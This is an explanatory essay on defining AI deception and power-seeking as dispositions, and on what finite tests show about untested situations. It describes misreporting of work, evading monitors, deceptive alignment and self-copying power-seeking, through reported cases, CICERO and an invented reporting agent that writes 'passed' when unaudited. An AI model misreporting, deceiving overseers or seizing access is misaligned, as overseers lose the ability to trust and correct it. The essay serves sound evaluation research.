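# Defining deception and power-seeking in AI as dispositions, and the objection from untested situations

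## What does it mean to call an AI system disposed to deceive?

In AI safety research, a deceptive system is, roughly, one whose behaviour gives people false beliefs, and a power-seeking system is one that gains more access, resources or control than its task requires. Both words come from descriptions of people. A person who deceives usually knows the truth and wants to hide it, but philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can know or want anything. Many researchers therefore define deception and power-seeking as dispositions, meaning tendencies to behave in certain ways in certain conditions, regardless of what happens inside the system. Whether such definitions can avoid assumptions about the mind is disputed.

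Developers have to decide whether to release models before this dispute is settled. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the October release of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed higher levels of deception than its predecessor, including cases in which it did not accurately disclose what it had done. The article also quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it "communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done". Jain's description implies nothing about the model's mind, but the Journal's word "deception" might, depending on what it means.

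According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, people familiar with internal discussions told Axios that the most advanced unreleased systems give deceptive explanations "meant to satisfy human monitors". The word "meant" implies an intention, and anonymous accounts of what a model wrote are weak evidence of one. But a company with such a model still has to decide whether to release it.

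### The traditional definition

On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The usual dictionary definition, to cause someone to believe what is false, is too broad, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* explains. It would count a white object that looks red in a certain light as a deceiver, as well as a person who sincerely but wrongly tells someone that there is no philosophy talk on Friday. Many philosophers use "deceive" only for what someone does on purpose, and "mislead" for causing a false belief whether or not it is intended.

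When an AI system is the deceiver and a human is the deceived, the human's false belief raises no special difficulty, since one can ask her what she thinks. If she sees through the false report, she has not been deceived. There is also little doubt that a system's output can cause her belief. The terms "intentionally" and "knows or believes to be false" are harder to apply, because both describe the deceiver's own state of mind.

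In the working paper *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Thormann traces the disagreement to rival views of what a belief is. Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays a certain causal role, such as tracking the truth. For interpretationists, having beliefs and desires means behaving in ways best explained by ascribing them. Under either view, it remains unsettled whether large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, have beliefs. Some interpretationists argue that beliefs and desires explain the models' behaviour better than weights and token prediction do. Sceptics reply that the behaviour is too unstable to be explained this way, or that the beliefs belong to a character the model is playing.

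The representationalist evidence comes from models' internal activity. Researchers record this activity while a model processes true and false statements, then train a second, simpler program (a "probe") to tell from it which statements were true. Several such probes work, but Thormann cites critics who doubt that the patterns they detect function as beliefs.

Talking about a model's beliefs only for convenience also causes problems. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, find that it is often helpful to treat a model as if it had beliefs. But those beliefs change easily with the model's context, and a model readily takes a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it. A false statement may then belong to a role, which makes it unclear whose belief the statement contradicts.

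Philosophers have proposed weaker definitions of deception, for reasons unrelated to machines, that might avoid these problems. On Thomas Carson's version, the deceiver need only *not believe* the false claim to be true. The motivating case is Michael, who has no view about the condition of a bridge but convinces Gertrude that it is safe, when in fact it is dangerous. A system with no beliefs would trivially meet Carson's condition on belief, so the remaining question would be whether it causes false beliefs "intentionally". Chisholm and Feehan drop the intention requirement as well and count any causing of a false belief as deception. Their definition applies to AI systems without controversy, but it also counts Steffi as a deceiver.

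AI researchers also disagree about whether deception requires a particular inner state. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach language to apes, requires that the deceiver mislead another agent while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines deception by the effects of a system's signals and sets mental states aside, as do other current research definitions.

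### Four claims that the word "deceptive" can make

In an invented example, an AI system called the reporting agent carries out software tasks by itself. At the end of each task, it runs an automatic check on its work and writes a short report. A human reader, who sees the report but not the check, rates the work. On one task the check fails, but the agent writes "passed" in its report, and the reader believes it.

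Someone who now calls the agent deceptive could be making any of four claims.

1. The agent *deceived* the reader on this occasion. This is a claim about a single event. The log of the check and a question to the reader will show that a false report produced a false belief. They will not show that it was deception in the traditional sense.
2. The agent *can* deceive. This is a claim about capability, about what the system is able to do when conditions favour it, for instance when somebody instructs it to.
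3. The agent *tends* to deceive. In AI evaluation the word for this is propensity. The claim concerns how often the agent would mislead its readers across situations of some kind, including situations that have not come up.
4. The agent *intends* to deceive. This is a mentalistic claim, a claim that the system has beliefs, desires, goals or intentions.

It is easy to confuse deceptive output, a tendency to produce it, and an intention to deceive. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates the differences with a program that flips two coins. One coin determines whether the program prints that it will trade on insider information, and the other determines whether it prints that it will admit this to the user. In a quarter of the runs, the result is "I will trade on insider information. I will not admit this to the user." The coins are independent, and nothing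 in the program selects concealment for what it would achieve, but someone who judges by the outcome alone would call the program deceitful in those runs. If the programmer loads the coins so that this result comes up nine times in ten, the program has a strong tendency to produce it but still has no intention to deceive.

A single false report may not be evidence of a tendency. A language model writes by scoring the possible next pieces of text and then, in many set-ups, picking among them partly at random. As Shkolnikov points out, a model can strongly favour the truthful answer and still produce the false one by chance. If the reporting agent would truthfully write "failed" 999 times in a thousand, the reader happened to see the rare false report.

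An AI system can be capable of deception without tending to deceive. Shkolnikov discusses experiments by the researcher Thilo Hagendorff in which the prompt gives a language model a goal ("you want to achieve state X") that it can reach only by deceiving somebody. A model that finds the deceptive move can work out how to deceive. But because the experimenter supplied the goal, the model's success is weak evidence of what it does when nobody gives it a goal.

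Tendency and intention are the hardest to tell apart from behaviour alone. By playing dead, an opossum regularly gives predators a false belief, but this may be only a fear reflex. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda distinguish such reflexive deception from strategic deception, and they hold that the difference depends on what the deceiver believes. The reporting agent might have a similar reflex. Suppose it learned from thousands of old reports, nearly all ending in "passed", to end every report that way whatever the check showed. Its readers would form a false belief every time a check failed.

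The claim about tendency matters most for the decision about release, because the developer wants to know how the agent will report to its users next month. The single event is over, and a capable model can usually produce a false sentence on request. A claim about intention would also bear on the decision, if anyone could establish it, but a claim about tendency looks easier to establish because it seems to require only evidence of behaviour.

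### What a disposition is

A glass that stands on a shelf for fifty years without being knocked is fragile the whole time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) draws the general lesson that a thing's actual behavior is never necessary for it to have a disposition. A glass tumbler and a clear plastic one may have had exactly the same history, but they still differ in what would happen if somebody dropped them.

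A disposition is a property that consists in how a thing would behave in certain conditions. The *stimulus condition* is the situation in which the disposition is supposed to show itself, and the *manifestation* is the behaviour that shows it. For fragility, the stimulus condition is something like a blow, and the manifestation is breaking. A *counterfactual* connects the two. It is a statement of what would happen if something were the case, whether or not it ever is, such as "if someone struck this glass, it would break".

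It is hard to do without the counterfactual, as the philosopher Rudolf Carnap found when he tried to introduce words like "soluble" by a rule about observable events. His rule was that if someone puts a thing into water, it is soluble exactly when it dissolves. The rule doesn't determine whether a sugar lump that nobody ever wets is soluble. Carnap accepted this consequence, but many other philosophers found it deeply problematic, because the dry lump surely is soluble. A definition that called an agent deceptive based only on its test log would likewise leave open whether the agent is disposed to deceive in untested situations, which is what the developer needs to know.

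Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed the *simple conditional analysis*, a counterfactual account on which a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C exactly when it would do M if C were the case. The analysis has well-known counterexamples, in which outside interference changes the disposition at the critical moment (finks), blocks its manifestation (masks) or imitates that manifestation (mimics). It is still adequate as a first statement of what we commit ourselves to when we call a thing disposed to do something.

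Applying the conditional analysis requires specifying the condition C and the manifestation M, which everyday words rarely do. For example, it is unclear whether something that survives a blow but snaps when twisted is fragile, or whether a house of cards manifests fragility when it collapses. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls words such as "fragile" *conventional* dispositions, as opposed to *canonical* ones, which specify both parts, as in "disposed to break in response to being struck". David Lewis proposed first translating the conventional word into canonical terms, then analysing the result.

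The conventional word "deceptive" covers many more kinds of behavior than "fragile" does. People deceive by packing a bag as though for a holiday, by saying something true that suggests something false, or by keeping quiet. The reporting agent could mislead its reader by leaving the check out of the report. No single pair of C and M covers all these cases, so a developer who wants to test for deception has to pick some pairs and leave others out.

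One dispositional claim about the reporting agent is that if it were to report on a failed check, and writing "passed" would earn it a higher rating than the truth, its report would tend to leave the reader believing that the check had passed. The stimulus condition is reporting on a failed check when a false "passed" would earn the higher rating, and the manifestation is the reader's false belief.

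The definition uses "tend" because an agent behaves less regularly than a glass. It may report honestly one day and falsely the next under the same conditions, so the claim is about how often it would deceive, and someone has to decide how often is too often. Whether the agent deceives also depends partly on the reader. An agent that falsely writes "passed" to a reader who never trusts such reports produces no false belief, though the agent itself may be no different from one that fools everybody.

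The claim mentions one belief, the human reader's, but no belief or desire of the agent's. The rating reflects how the reader scores reports, whether or not the agent wants a high score. The claim is therefore suitable for a *behavioural definition*, one that ascribes no belief-like or desire-like states to the system being classified.

However, the claim also covers many reports that nobody has seen, such as reports on other tasks, for other readers, or rated in other ways. Developers know that tests don't settle such cases. In September 2026 OpenAI amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model it had released that month, to add that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

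Calling the agent disposed to deceive assumes how it would behave in untested situations. According to the generalisation objection, a reconstruction from premises that different writers hold, that assumption can only come from a claim about what the agent believes or wants. If so, the behavioural definition depends on the claims about a mind that it was supposed to avoid.

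## How do researchers define deception and power-seeking without assuming a mind?

The generalisation objection applies to a definition only if the definition covers untested situations. Published definitions of AI deception usually do, through words such as "tends", "systematic" or "because". They differ mainly in what they use in place of the deceiver's intention.

### Deception as an effect on people

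Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions*, define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. They avoid the dispute over whether AI systems have beliefs and desires by looking for regular patterns of behaviour that tend to create false beliefs. They count a pattern as deception when it results from the system optimising for something other than accuracy. They take this approach because AI systems that spread false beliefs across society would do harm however the debate about definitions was settled.

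One of Park and colleagues' main cases is CICERO, an AI system that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Meta trained it to be largely honest. In the game records, they found that CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then told England that it would defend England there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. One such episode might be a fluke, but CICERO regularly created false beliefs that helped it win, which makes it deceptive on their definition, whether or not it wanted anything.

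A true statement can be part of a deceptive pattern. In Hoodwinked, a text game in which one player secretly kills the others, AI systems playing the killer often made remarks such as "It's so sad to see that Billy has died." These remarks made the other players less likely to identify the killer. Park and colleagues think it reasonable to call behaviour deceptive when it consistently misleads others in a way that serves the system's goals.

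The word "systematic" implies a claim about untested situations. A pattern in forty recorded games describes only those games, but someone who calls the player deceptive expects the pattern to continue in the next one. Park and colleagues want people to rely on that expectation. They answer the objection that a language model only plays roles by saying that it is still important to monitor a model's tendency to adopt deceptive roles.

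The words "in the pursuit of" are harder to separate from a mind. Park and colleagues identify the outcome from the system's training or functioning, so CICERO's outcome is winning and the reporting agent's would be a high rating. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, thinks this definition arguably still attributes intentions, and his own definition leaves pursuit out. He counts a statement as deceptive about a question if it tends to push the addressee's opinion "further away from the beliefs that she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions". Conditions are semi-ideal when she has received all the available relevant information and has had enough time to think about the question, though she may still reason badly.

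For example, suppose a reader gives a claim a 50% chance of being true and would settle on 70% under semi-ideal conditions. A statement that tends to lower her estimate to 40% is deceptive. So is one that tends to raise it to 95%, because she ends up 25 points away from 70%, farther than the 20 points at which she started.

Tarsney leaves out the system's mental states partly because, even if everyone agreed that AI systems had some, it would be hard to establish which ones a particular system had. More importantly, a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". He also avoids defining deception in terms of truth or evidence, because he doesn't want developers or regulators to decide for everyone which beliefs are rational. Such a definition would not count a system as deceptive if it hid evidence of vaccine side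 effects to lead people to the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe.

Read literally, the definition may not count the reporting agent's false "passed" as deceptive, which is an awkward result. Tarsney uses "available" information to mean information available to humanity as a whole, such as what is on the public internet. This excludes the log of a failed check on a company's private server, so the reader could go on trusting the report even under semi-ideal conditions. A developer could fix this by counting the log as available. This would fit with Tarsney's own policy proposals, which include requiring AI-generated content to carry a record of the full, unedited output behind it.

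Two parts of Tarsney's definition go beyond what anyone has observed. "Tends" covers addressees who have not read the statement, and "would endorse" covers conditions that the actual addressee is not in. Both are claims about people, which researchers can test by experiment. But Tarsney classifies statements, and a developer deciding whether to release a system needs to know whether the system itself is deceptive. To assess that, Tarsney would compare the beliefs of many people, on a wide range of questions, before they see the system's output, after they see it, and under the closest achievable approximation to semi-ideal conditions. He estimates that this would take at least thousands of hours of human work for a single model, and it is cheap to fine-tune a model into new variants, each needing its own assessment. In practice, evaluators would test a sample of questions and assume that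 the system behaves similarly on the rest.

In a footnote, Tarsney allows that a system that intends to deceive might mislead people in a wider range of circumstances than one that does not, which is also the starting point of the generalisation objection. He replies that once someone has chosen a theory of intention, whether a system has intentions is an empirical question, and the answer may well help to predict risks. The dispute over which theory is right is largely separate. On this view, an evaluator could use a system's internal states to predict its behaviour without deciding whether any of them counts as an intention.

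### Definitions that mention goals and benefits

Critics complain that purely effect-based definitions, like the dictionary definition, count honest errors as deception. Several researchers therefore also require that the false belief benefit the system.

*A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* (Dung, 2025) begins with a minimal condition for being capable of deception. As Thormann quotes it, the system must be able to behave in ways that cause false beliefs, and the behaviour must occur because those beliefs are "conducive to the entity's goals". For Dung, a system has a goal if ascribing the goal helps explain or predict what the system does, even if no state inside the system represents the goal and selects its actions.

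This thin sense of "goal" brings untested situations into the definition. If we attribute to the reporting agent the goal of getting high ratings because doing so helps us predict its reports, we are already committed to some view of reports it has not written. Tarsney raises a different worry about definitions of this type, such as the one by Carroll and colleagues, on which a system manipulates people if it acts *as if* it were pursuing an incentive to change them. He points out that a system's behaviour as a whole might not fit any coherent set of incentives and yet push people consistently in one direction. Similarly, a system that reliably misled people might not fit any coherent set of goals in Dung's sense, and it would then fail the minimal condition.

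The word "because" also matters. If the reporting agent writes "passed" only out of a habit picked up from old reports, its readers' false beliefs play no part in explaining the habit, and the agent does not deceive in Dung's sense. It might deceive in that sense if the habit formed because misled readers gave higher ratings. The reports could be identical in both cases, so an evaluator would need to know how the agent came to write them.

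Dung distinguishes the tendency to deceive from the capacity to do so. A system that meets the minimal condition has a "deception profile" with five dimensions: skilfulness, learning, deceptive inclination, explicitness and situational awareness. Two systems may both be capable of deception but differ widely in their inclination to deceive. He argues that all five dimensions matter for assessing risk and that researchers can study them empirically. The division is sensible for the release decision, but a developer can learn little about next month's reports from the minimal condition alone.

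Another way to tie deception to the system's advantage comes from biology, where researchers describe animals as deceiving one another without settling what the animals think. The 2025 survey also titled *AI Deception*, by Chen and colleagues, applies this approach to a sender (the AI system) and a receiver (a person or another system). A signal is deceptive if it leads the receiver to a belief that meets three conditions:

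- The receiver's action brings the sender an actual or potential gain.
- The action is a rational response to the belief.
- The belief is "objectively misaligned with the signaler's belief".

Chen and colleagues present this as a functional definition that does not attribute intentions to the model. It still attributes a belief to the sender, so as written it is not a behavioural definition. Elsewhere in the survey they describe deceptive signals as ones that systematically induce *false* beliefs, which doesn't require the sender to have a belief. But the two are not equivalent. Suppose the reporting agent mistakes a passed check for a failed one and writes "passed" anyway. The reader's belief is true, but it conflicts with whatever in the agent corresponds to a belief. Only the formal definition can count this report as deceptive.

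Chen and colleagues' survey normally classes a plausible invented reference as a hallucination, an error caused by a gap in the model's abilities, even if it happens to please the user. The survey is unusually explicit about what other behaviour would make it deception. The model would have to become more likely to invent references as the gain from doing so rose, the behaviour would have to recur reliably and strengthen across similar contexts, and controlled experiments would have to show that it influenced what users believed and did. Whether one invented reference is deceptive therefore depends on how the model responds to other questions, including ones nobody has asked it.

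It is also unclear what counts as a gain for an AI system. Tarsney discusses a similar definition by Kenton and colleagues (2021), who adapted it from work on animal communication. They suggest that a system benefits when an outcome serves its training objective, or an objective inferred from its behavior in situations unlike those it was trained on. Tarsney finds the training objective too narrow, and thinks inferring an objective brings back most of the difficulties of attributing preferences. The inference also requires evidence from unfamiliar situations, and developers usually lack that evidence.

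By contrast, Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) uses openly intentional terms. It defines strategic deception as an attempt to "systematically cause a false belief in another entity in order to accomplish some outcome". The phrase "in order to" replaces "intentionally" in the traditional definition. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for such behaviour, regards the two as nearly identical in theory, but finds it much clearer in practice whether a deception serves some outcome than whether it is intentional. Failed attempts also count. A person who lies to everyone about unrelated things, with no plan, is not strategically deceptive, and neither is a model that flatters users merely because its training data contained flattery.

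A definition in terms of goals still involves claims about untested situations. Apollo Research is mainly interested in goals that remain stable across contexts, rather than those a user supplies in a prompt. It calls a model *deceptively aligned* when the model has goals its designers did not intend and uses strategic deception to achieve them. If the deception disappears when the instructions are edited to say that the model should be honest, the model has shown instances of deceptively aligned behaviour but is not deceptively aligned. Testing this mentalistic claim therefore requires seeing how the model behaves when pushed towards honesty.

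Apollo Research's most extreme example is a deceptively aligned model whose designers have such good controls that they would certainly catch any misbehaviour. The model therefore always behaves as they intend, and nothing in its record distinguishes it from an honest model. The two differ only in what they would do if the controls failed.

### Defining belief and intention by behaviour

Researchers can keep the words "belief" and "intention" by defining them by how an agent would act. In *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) start from Carson's definition of deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. They want to keep the structure of this definition without taking a side on whether AI systems have minds.

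A structural causal game is a diagram of causes and effects in a situation with several agents. It contains chance events, the agents' decisions, and a utility for each agent, a number that measures how well things turn out for that agent. Arrows show what influences what and what each agent observes. Each agent chooses a policy, or rule for acting on what it observes, that maximises its expected utility.

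In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows its own strength and chooses to defend or retreat. A target sees this choice, but not the signaller's strength, and decides whether to attack. The signaller gains 2 points if the target does not attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The target gains 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one. In one equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own policy, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller gets 2 points by defending, but would get only 1 by retreating because the target would attack.

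Ward and colleagues infer what the target believes by changing what it observes. Under their definition, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim was true and would have acted differently had it known the claim was false. If the target could see the signaller's strength, it would attack only weak signallers. In the actual game it never attacks, which is how it would act if it could see that the signaller was strong. It therefore believes that the signaller is strong, and this belief is false when the signaller is weak.

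Researchers say that an agent intends an effect if it would have decided differently had the effect been guaranteed anyway. To apply this to the signaller, suppose the target was never going to attack. A weak signaller would then get 3 points by retreating and only 2 by defending, so it would retreat. In the actual game it defends, so it must be defending to prevent the attack.

The last condition for deception is that the signaller does not believe the claim that it is strong. The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so its decision does not depend on whether the claim is true, and by the definition of belief it does not believe the claim. A weak signaller that defends therefore meets every part of the definition and deceives the target.

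Oddly, this reasoning implies that a strong signaller doesn't believe it is strong, even though it has observed that it is, because it would have defended anyway. Ward and colleagues equate belief with what philosophers call acceptance, which is acting as though one were certain of something, so information that doesn't affect an agent's decision is not a belief, even if the agent has it. This matters little in the war game, where a strong signaller misleads nobody, but it could matter a good deal in a language model that stores many facts and uses few of them in any one answer.

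The definition excludes some honest mistakes. Suppose one submarine truthfully signals the location of a minefield to another, but noise garbles the message and the second submarine forms a false belief. The first submarine did not intend this, so it did not deceive. Or suppose a tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99% of the time makes a wrong call. He intends the player to believe the call, but he believes it himself, so he does not deceive either.

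We can apply the same method to the reporting agent. Suppose the reader has already committed to giving the high rating whatever the report says, and something else, such as a small reward for accuracy, slightly favours the truth. An agent that wrote "passed" to get the rating would now write "failed", while one that wrote it out of habit would still write "passed". The test distinguishes the two agents without looking inside them, but using it requires knowing what they would do in the changed situation.

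In the war game, we know this because we assume that the agents maximise their utility. Once the modeller has written down the utilities, we can calculate what a weak signaller would do if the target never attacked. A trained system, however, may not maximise anything, and the utility a modeller assigns to it is a hypothesis about how it will act. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs and intentions may not be identifiable from behaviour.

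Researchers can create some of the changed situations and observe what the model does. *Tall Tales at Different Scales* treats a model as observing a claim when the claim appears in its input. If the input describes John's car as blue, the model answers that the car is blue, and changing "blue" to "red" changes the answer. In experiments on two families of models, Shkolnikov found direct evidence that what the recipient of a message knows can affect how strongly a model prefers the deceptive option. Shkolnikov adds that even evidence of a deceptive mechanism would not establish that the model is an agent in the deception. Each experiment replaces one counterfactual with an observation, but what the model would do with every other prompt remains untested.

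### Power-seeking

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, states the range of situations more explicitly than any of these definitions of deception. A system engages in misaligned power-seeking when it tries to gain or keep power in ways that its designers did not intend, because of a problem with its objectives. It meets Carlsmith's *practical* standard if it does not do this on any input it will in fact receive, and his *full* standard if it does not do this on any physically possible input.

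Suppose the reporting agent would copy itself to another server if it came across an administrator's password in a log. If no log it reads ever contains one, the agent meets the practical standard but fails the full one. Apollo Research's perfectly controlled model is similar, since it would misbehave only in conditions that never arise.

The practical standard is closer to what a developer cares about, because a system does harm only through what it actually does. A developer can also help a system meet this standard by controlling its circumstances, such as by keeping passwords out of the logs. But the inputs a system will receive are not the ones evaluators have tried. Most of them arrive after release, and an agent partly determines its own inputs through the files it opens and the people it writes to, so predicting those inputs requires already knowing something about how the agent will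 behave.

The full standard removes this dependence on the future, but it also includes inputs that no evaluator would think to try. Few people would meet an equivalent standard that covered every physically possible threat, drug and bribe.

Carlsmith's account uses some mental terms. He worries about systems that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. But his distinction between inputs does not depend on those terms. A behavioural version could replace misaligned power-seeking with gaining more access, resources or control than the task requires, and keep the two standards unchanged.

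That version would need a way to measure power. Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues supply one in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They model an environment as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another and a reward for being in each state. The power of a state is, roughly, how well an ideal agent starting there could do on average across many different possible rewards:

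$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn at random from some distribution, and $V^{*}_{R}(s)$ is the total reward that the best policy for $R$ would collect starting from state $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent gets the reward of its current state whatever it does next, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

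Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A switched-off agent can only stay off, so its state has a power of 0.5, the average of one such number. A switched-on agent can move to any of three states and stay there. An ideal agent would pick the best of the three, so the power is 0.75, the average of the highest of three such numbers. If a password gave access to a fourth state, the power would rise to 0.8.

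This calculation doesn't depend on what a trained system would do. The value $V^{*}_{R}$ is calculated for an ideal agent, so a program that takes every password it finds and one that ignores them all have the same power in the same state. Similarly, we can say that a chess player has a winning position without knowing whether she will find the winning moves.

Turner and colleagues also prove that in environments with certain symmetries, the best policies for most reward functions tend to steer towards states with more power. This gives some reason to expect power-seeking from systems that are very good at maximising a reward. But the theorem is about optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal. To say that a particular system tends to seek power, an evaluator would have to add how it chooses, for example that it tends to take actions leading to more power than its task requires.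 The measure then describes the manifestation without mentioning the system's goals. The evaluator still has to specify the stimulus condition, which is the range of situations in which the system faces such choices.

The definitions compare as follows in the mental terms that they apply to the AI system and the situations that they cover:

| Definition | Mental terms used of the system | Situations covered |
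|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | None literally, but "pursuit" of an outcome | All those in which the pattern of false beliefs is supposed to hold |
| Tarsney | None | A statement's effect on its addressees, compared with what they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions |
| Dung | "Goals", as useful ascriptions | Those in which the system can deceive; inclination is a separate dimension |
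| Chen and colleagues | The sender's "belief" | The signal itself and similar contexts in which it would recur |
| Apollo Research | Attempts and goals | Contexts across which the goal is stable; for deceptive alignment, also prompts that discourage deception |
| Ward and colleagues | Belief and intention, both defined by behaviour | One game, and versions of it with changed observations or outcomes |
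| Carlsmith | Objectives, plans and models of the world | Inputs that the system will in fact receive, or all physically possible inputs |
| Turner and colleagues | None | One state of an environment, whatever the system there would do |

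## What can a finite set of tests show about untested situations?

Step by step, the generalisation objection to these definitions goes like this:

1. A safety claim is useful only if it covers situations that nobody has tested.
2. The record of any finite set of tests fits many patterns of behaviour, which conflict with one another in untested situations.
3. A useful safety claim therefore needs a rule for projecting from tested cases to untested ones.
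4. For deception and power-seeking, the only workable rule cites what the system believes or wants.
5. A dispositional definition of deception or power-seeking is therefore not neutral on whether the system has beliefs and desires.

Premise 1 is hard to deny when a developer is deciding whether to release a system. Even if the reporting agent did only the kinds of task that appeared in its tests, next month's files, dates and readers would be new. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that approved outputs alone can't show that a system is aligned, and that there must also be evidence that its dispositions stay stable under "perturbation, distribution shift and changing incentives". A distribution shift is a change in the mix of situations a system meets. Zare reaches this view through Aristotle's account of character, but premise 1 needs only the demand for stability.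 Premise 1 leaves open how many untested situations the claim must cover. Carlsmith's practical and full standards are two possible answers.

### A thousand tests without a false report

Suppose the developer gives the reporting agent 1,000 tasks on which the check always fails, and the agent truthfully writes "failed" every time. At least two policies fit this record:

- The *truthful policy* is to report whatever the check showed.
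- The *log-dependent policy* is to report what the check showed if there is an audit log, a separate record that someone could later compare with the report. If there is no log, the policy is to write "passed".

Every test had an audit log because the developer needed one to mark the reports, so the two policies would have produced the same 1,000 reports. Neither policy refers to beliefs or desires, and a few lines of ordinary code could implement either one.

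The record does put a limit on how often the agent misreports in situations like the tests. Let $p$ be the chance of a false report on a failed check, and assume that the tests are independent draws from the same range of situations. The chance of seeing no false report in 1,000 tests is then $(1-p)^{1000}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

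If the true rate were above about 0.3%, the chance of a clean record would be less than 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests, a common shortcut, gives the same rate of about 0.3%.

The bound holds only for the test distribution, in which every case has a log. Suppose that 5% of failed checks in real use have no log. Under the log-dependent policy, the agent would misreport all of these and none of the others, so 10,000 failed checks would produce about 500 false reports. Someone who applied the bound to real use would expect at most about 30.

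More tests with logs would not help distinguish the truthful policy from the log-dependent one. A million such tests would lower the bound to 0.0003%, but the log-dependent policy would still produce false reports in 5% of real cases. Suppose the developer thought before testing that the truthful policy was nine times as likely. Either policy would be certain to produce the clean record, so the odds after testing are still nine to one. The tests do count heavily against other possibilities. An agent that misreported 1% of failed checks at random would have had only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of producing a clean record.

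*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar mismatch. Black-box evaluation uses only a system's inputs and outputs, and usually relies on the assumption that performance in tests puts an upper limit on the risk in use. The assumption fails if the system's behaviour depends on a feature that is rare in the tests and common in use. For example, a benchmark might contain almost no toxic prompts, while some real users write mostly in toxic language. If a feature occurs in one test case in 10,000, 1,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. The paper also covers models that can tell when someone is evaluating them, but the arithmetic is the same for a system that merely responds to the feature.

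The developer could avoid the mismatch by drawing the tests at random from real use. If 5% of those cases had no log, a random sample of 100 would include at least one such case more than 99% of the time, revealing the log-dependent policy. The developer wouldn't need to guess beforehand that logs matter. But before release there is no real use to draw from, and after release the developer can sample this month's cases but not next month's. Treating next month's cases as draws from the same distribution is itself a rule for projecting, though it doesn't mention beliefs or goals.

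A developer who suspects that logs matter can hide a log from the agent and test that condition directly. If 300 such tests produced no false report, the upper bound on the rate of false reports without a log would be about 1%. But the agent might misreport when the reader is new to the company, or when a task has run for more than a week. Twenty such yes-or-no features have 1,048,576 combinations, and 1,000 tests can cover at most 1,000 of them. For each untested combination, some policy fits the whole record and still produces a false report in that combination. Premise 2 is true, and careful test design reduces the number of worrying alternatives but does not eliminate them all.

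### Green, grue and the choice between patterns

Most people would still expect an agent with 1,000 truthful reports to keep reporting truthfully. In his lecture *The New Riddle of Induction*, the main source for premises 2 and 3, Nelson Goodman asks what makes one such expectation better than another. Suppose that all the emeralds examined before time *t* are green. This seems to support the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. Goodman then introduces the word "grue", which applies to things examined before *t* if they are green and to all other things if they are blue.

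Every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green. If a run of green emeralds supports "all emeralds are green" just by providing instances of it, the same run supports "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses conflict about the next emerald examined after *t*, which would be green under the first and blue under the second. Neither hypothesis requires any emerald to change colour. Goodman doesn't doubt that green is the right prediction, but he argues that "past regularities continue" can't be the reason, because the emeralds are regular in both respects.

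We can do the same with reports. We'll call a report *trulse* if it is true and a log exists, or if it is false and no log exists. All 1,000 of the agent's reports were true and a log existed for each, so all were also trulse. The agent follows the truthful policy if it goes on writing true reports, and the log-dependent policy if it goes on writing trulse reports about failed checks.

We can't dismiss "trulse" as contrived just because its definition mentions logs, since "true" can also be defined in a way that mentions them. Goodman answered the same objection to "grue", whose definition mentions a time. He introduced "bleen" for things that are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. Someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green", because a green thing is grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise. Likewise, if we call a report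 "fralse" when it is false and has a log or is true and has no log, then a true report is trulse if it has a log and fralse if it doesn't.

This matters for anyone who would choose the truthful policy because it is simpler. In English it has fewer conditions, but in the other language the log-dependent policy for failed checks is just "write a trulse report". Counting conditions can't settle the choice, because the count depends on the vocabulary. We have to treat some ways of classifying situations as more natural than others before the tests can favour one policy. This is the rule that premise 3 asks for. (Philosophers have linked the riddle to Saul Kripke's puzzle about what makes it true that someone is following one rule and not another.)

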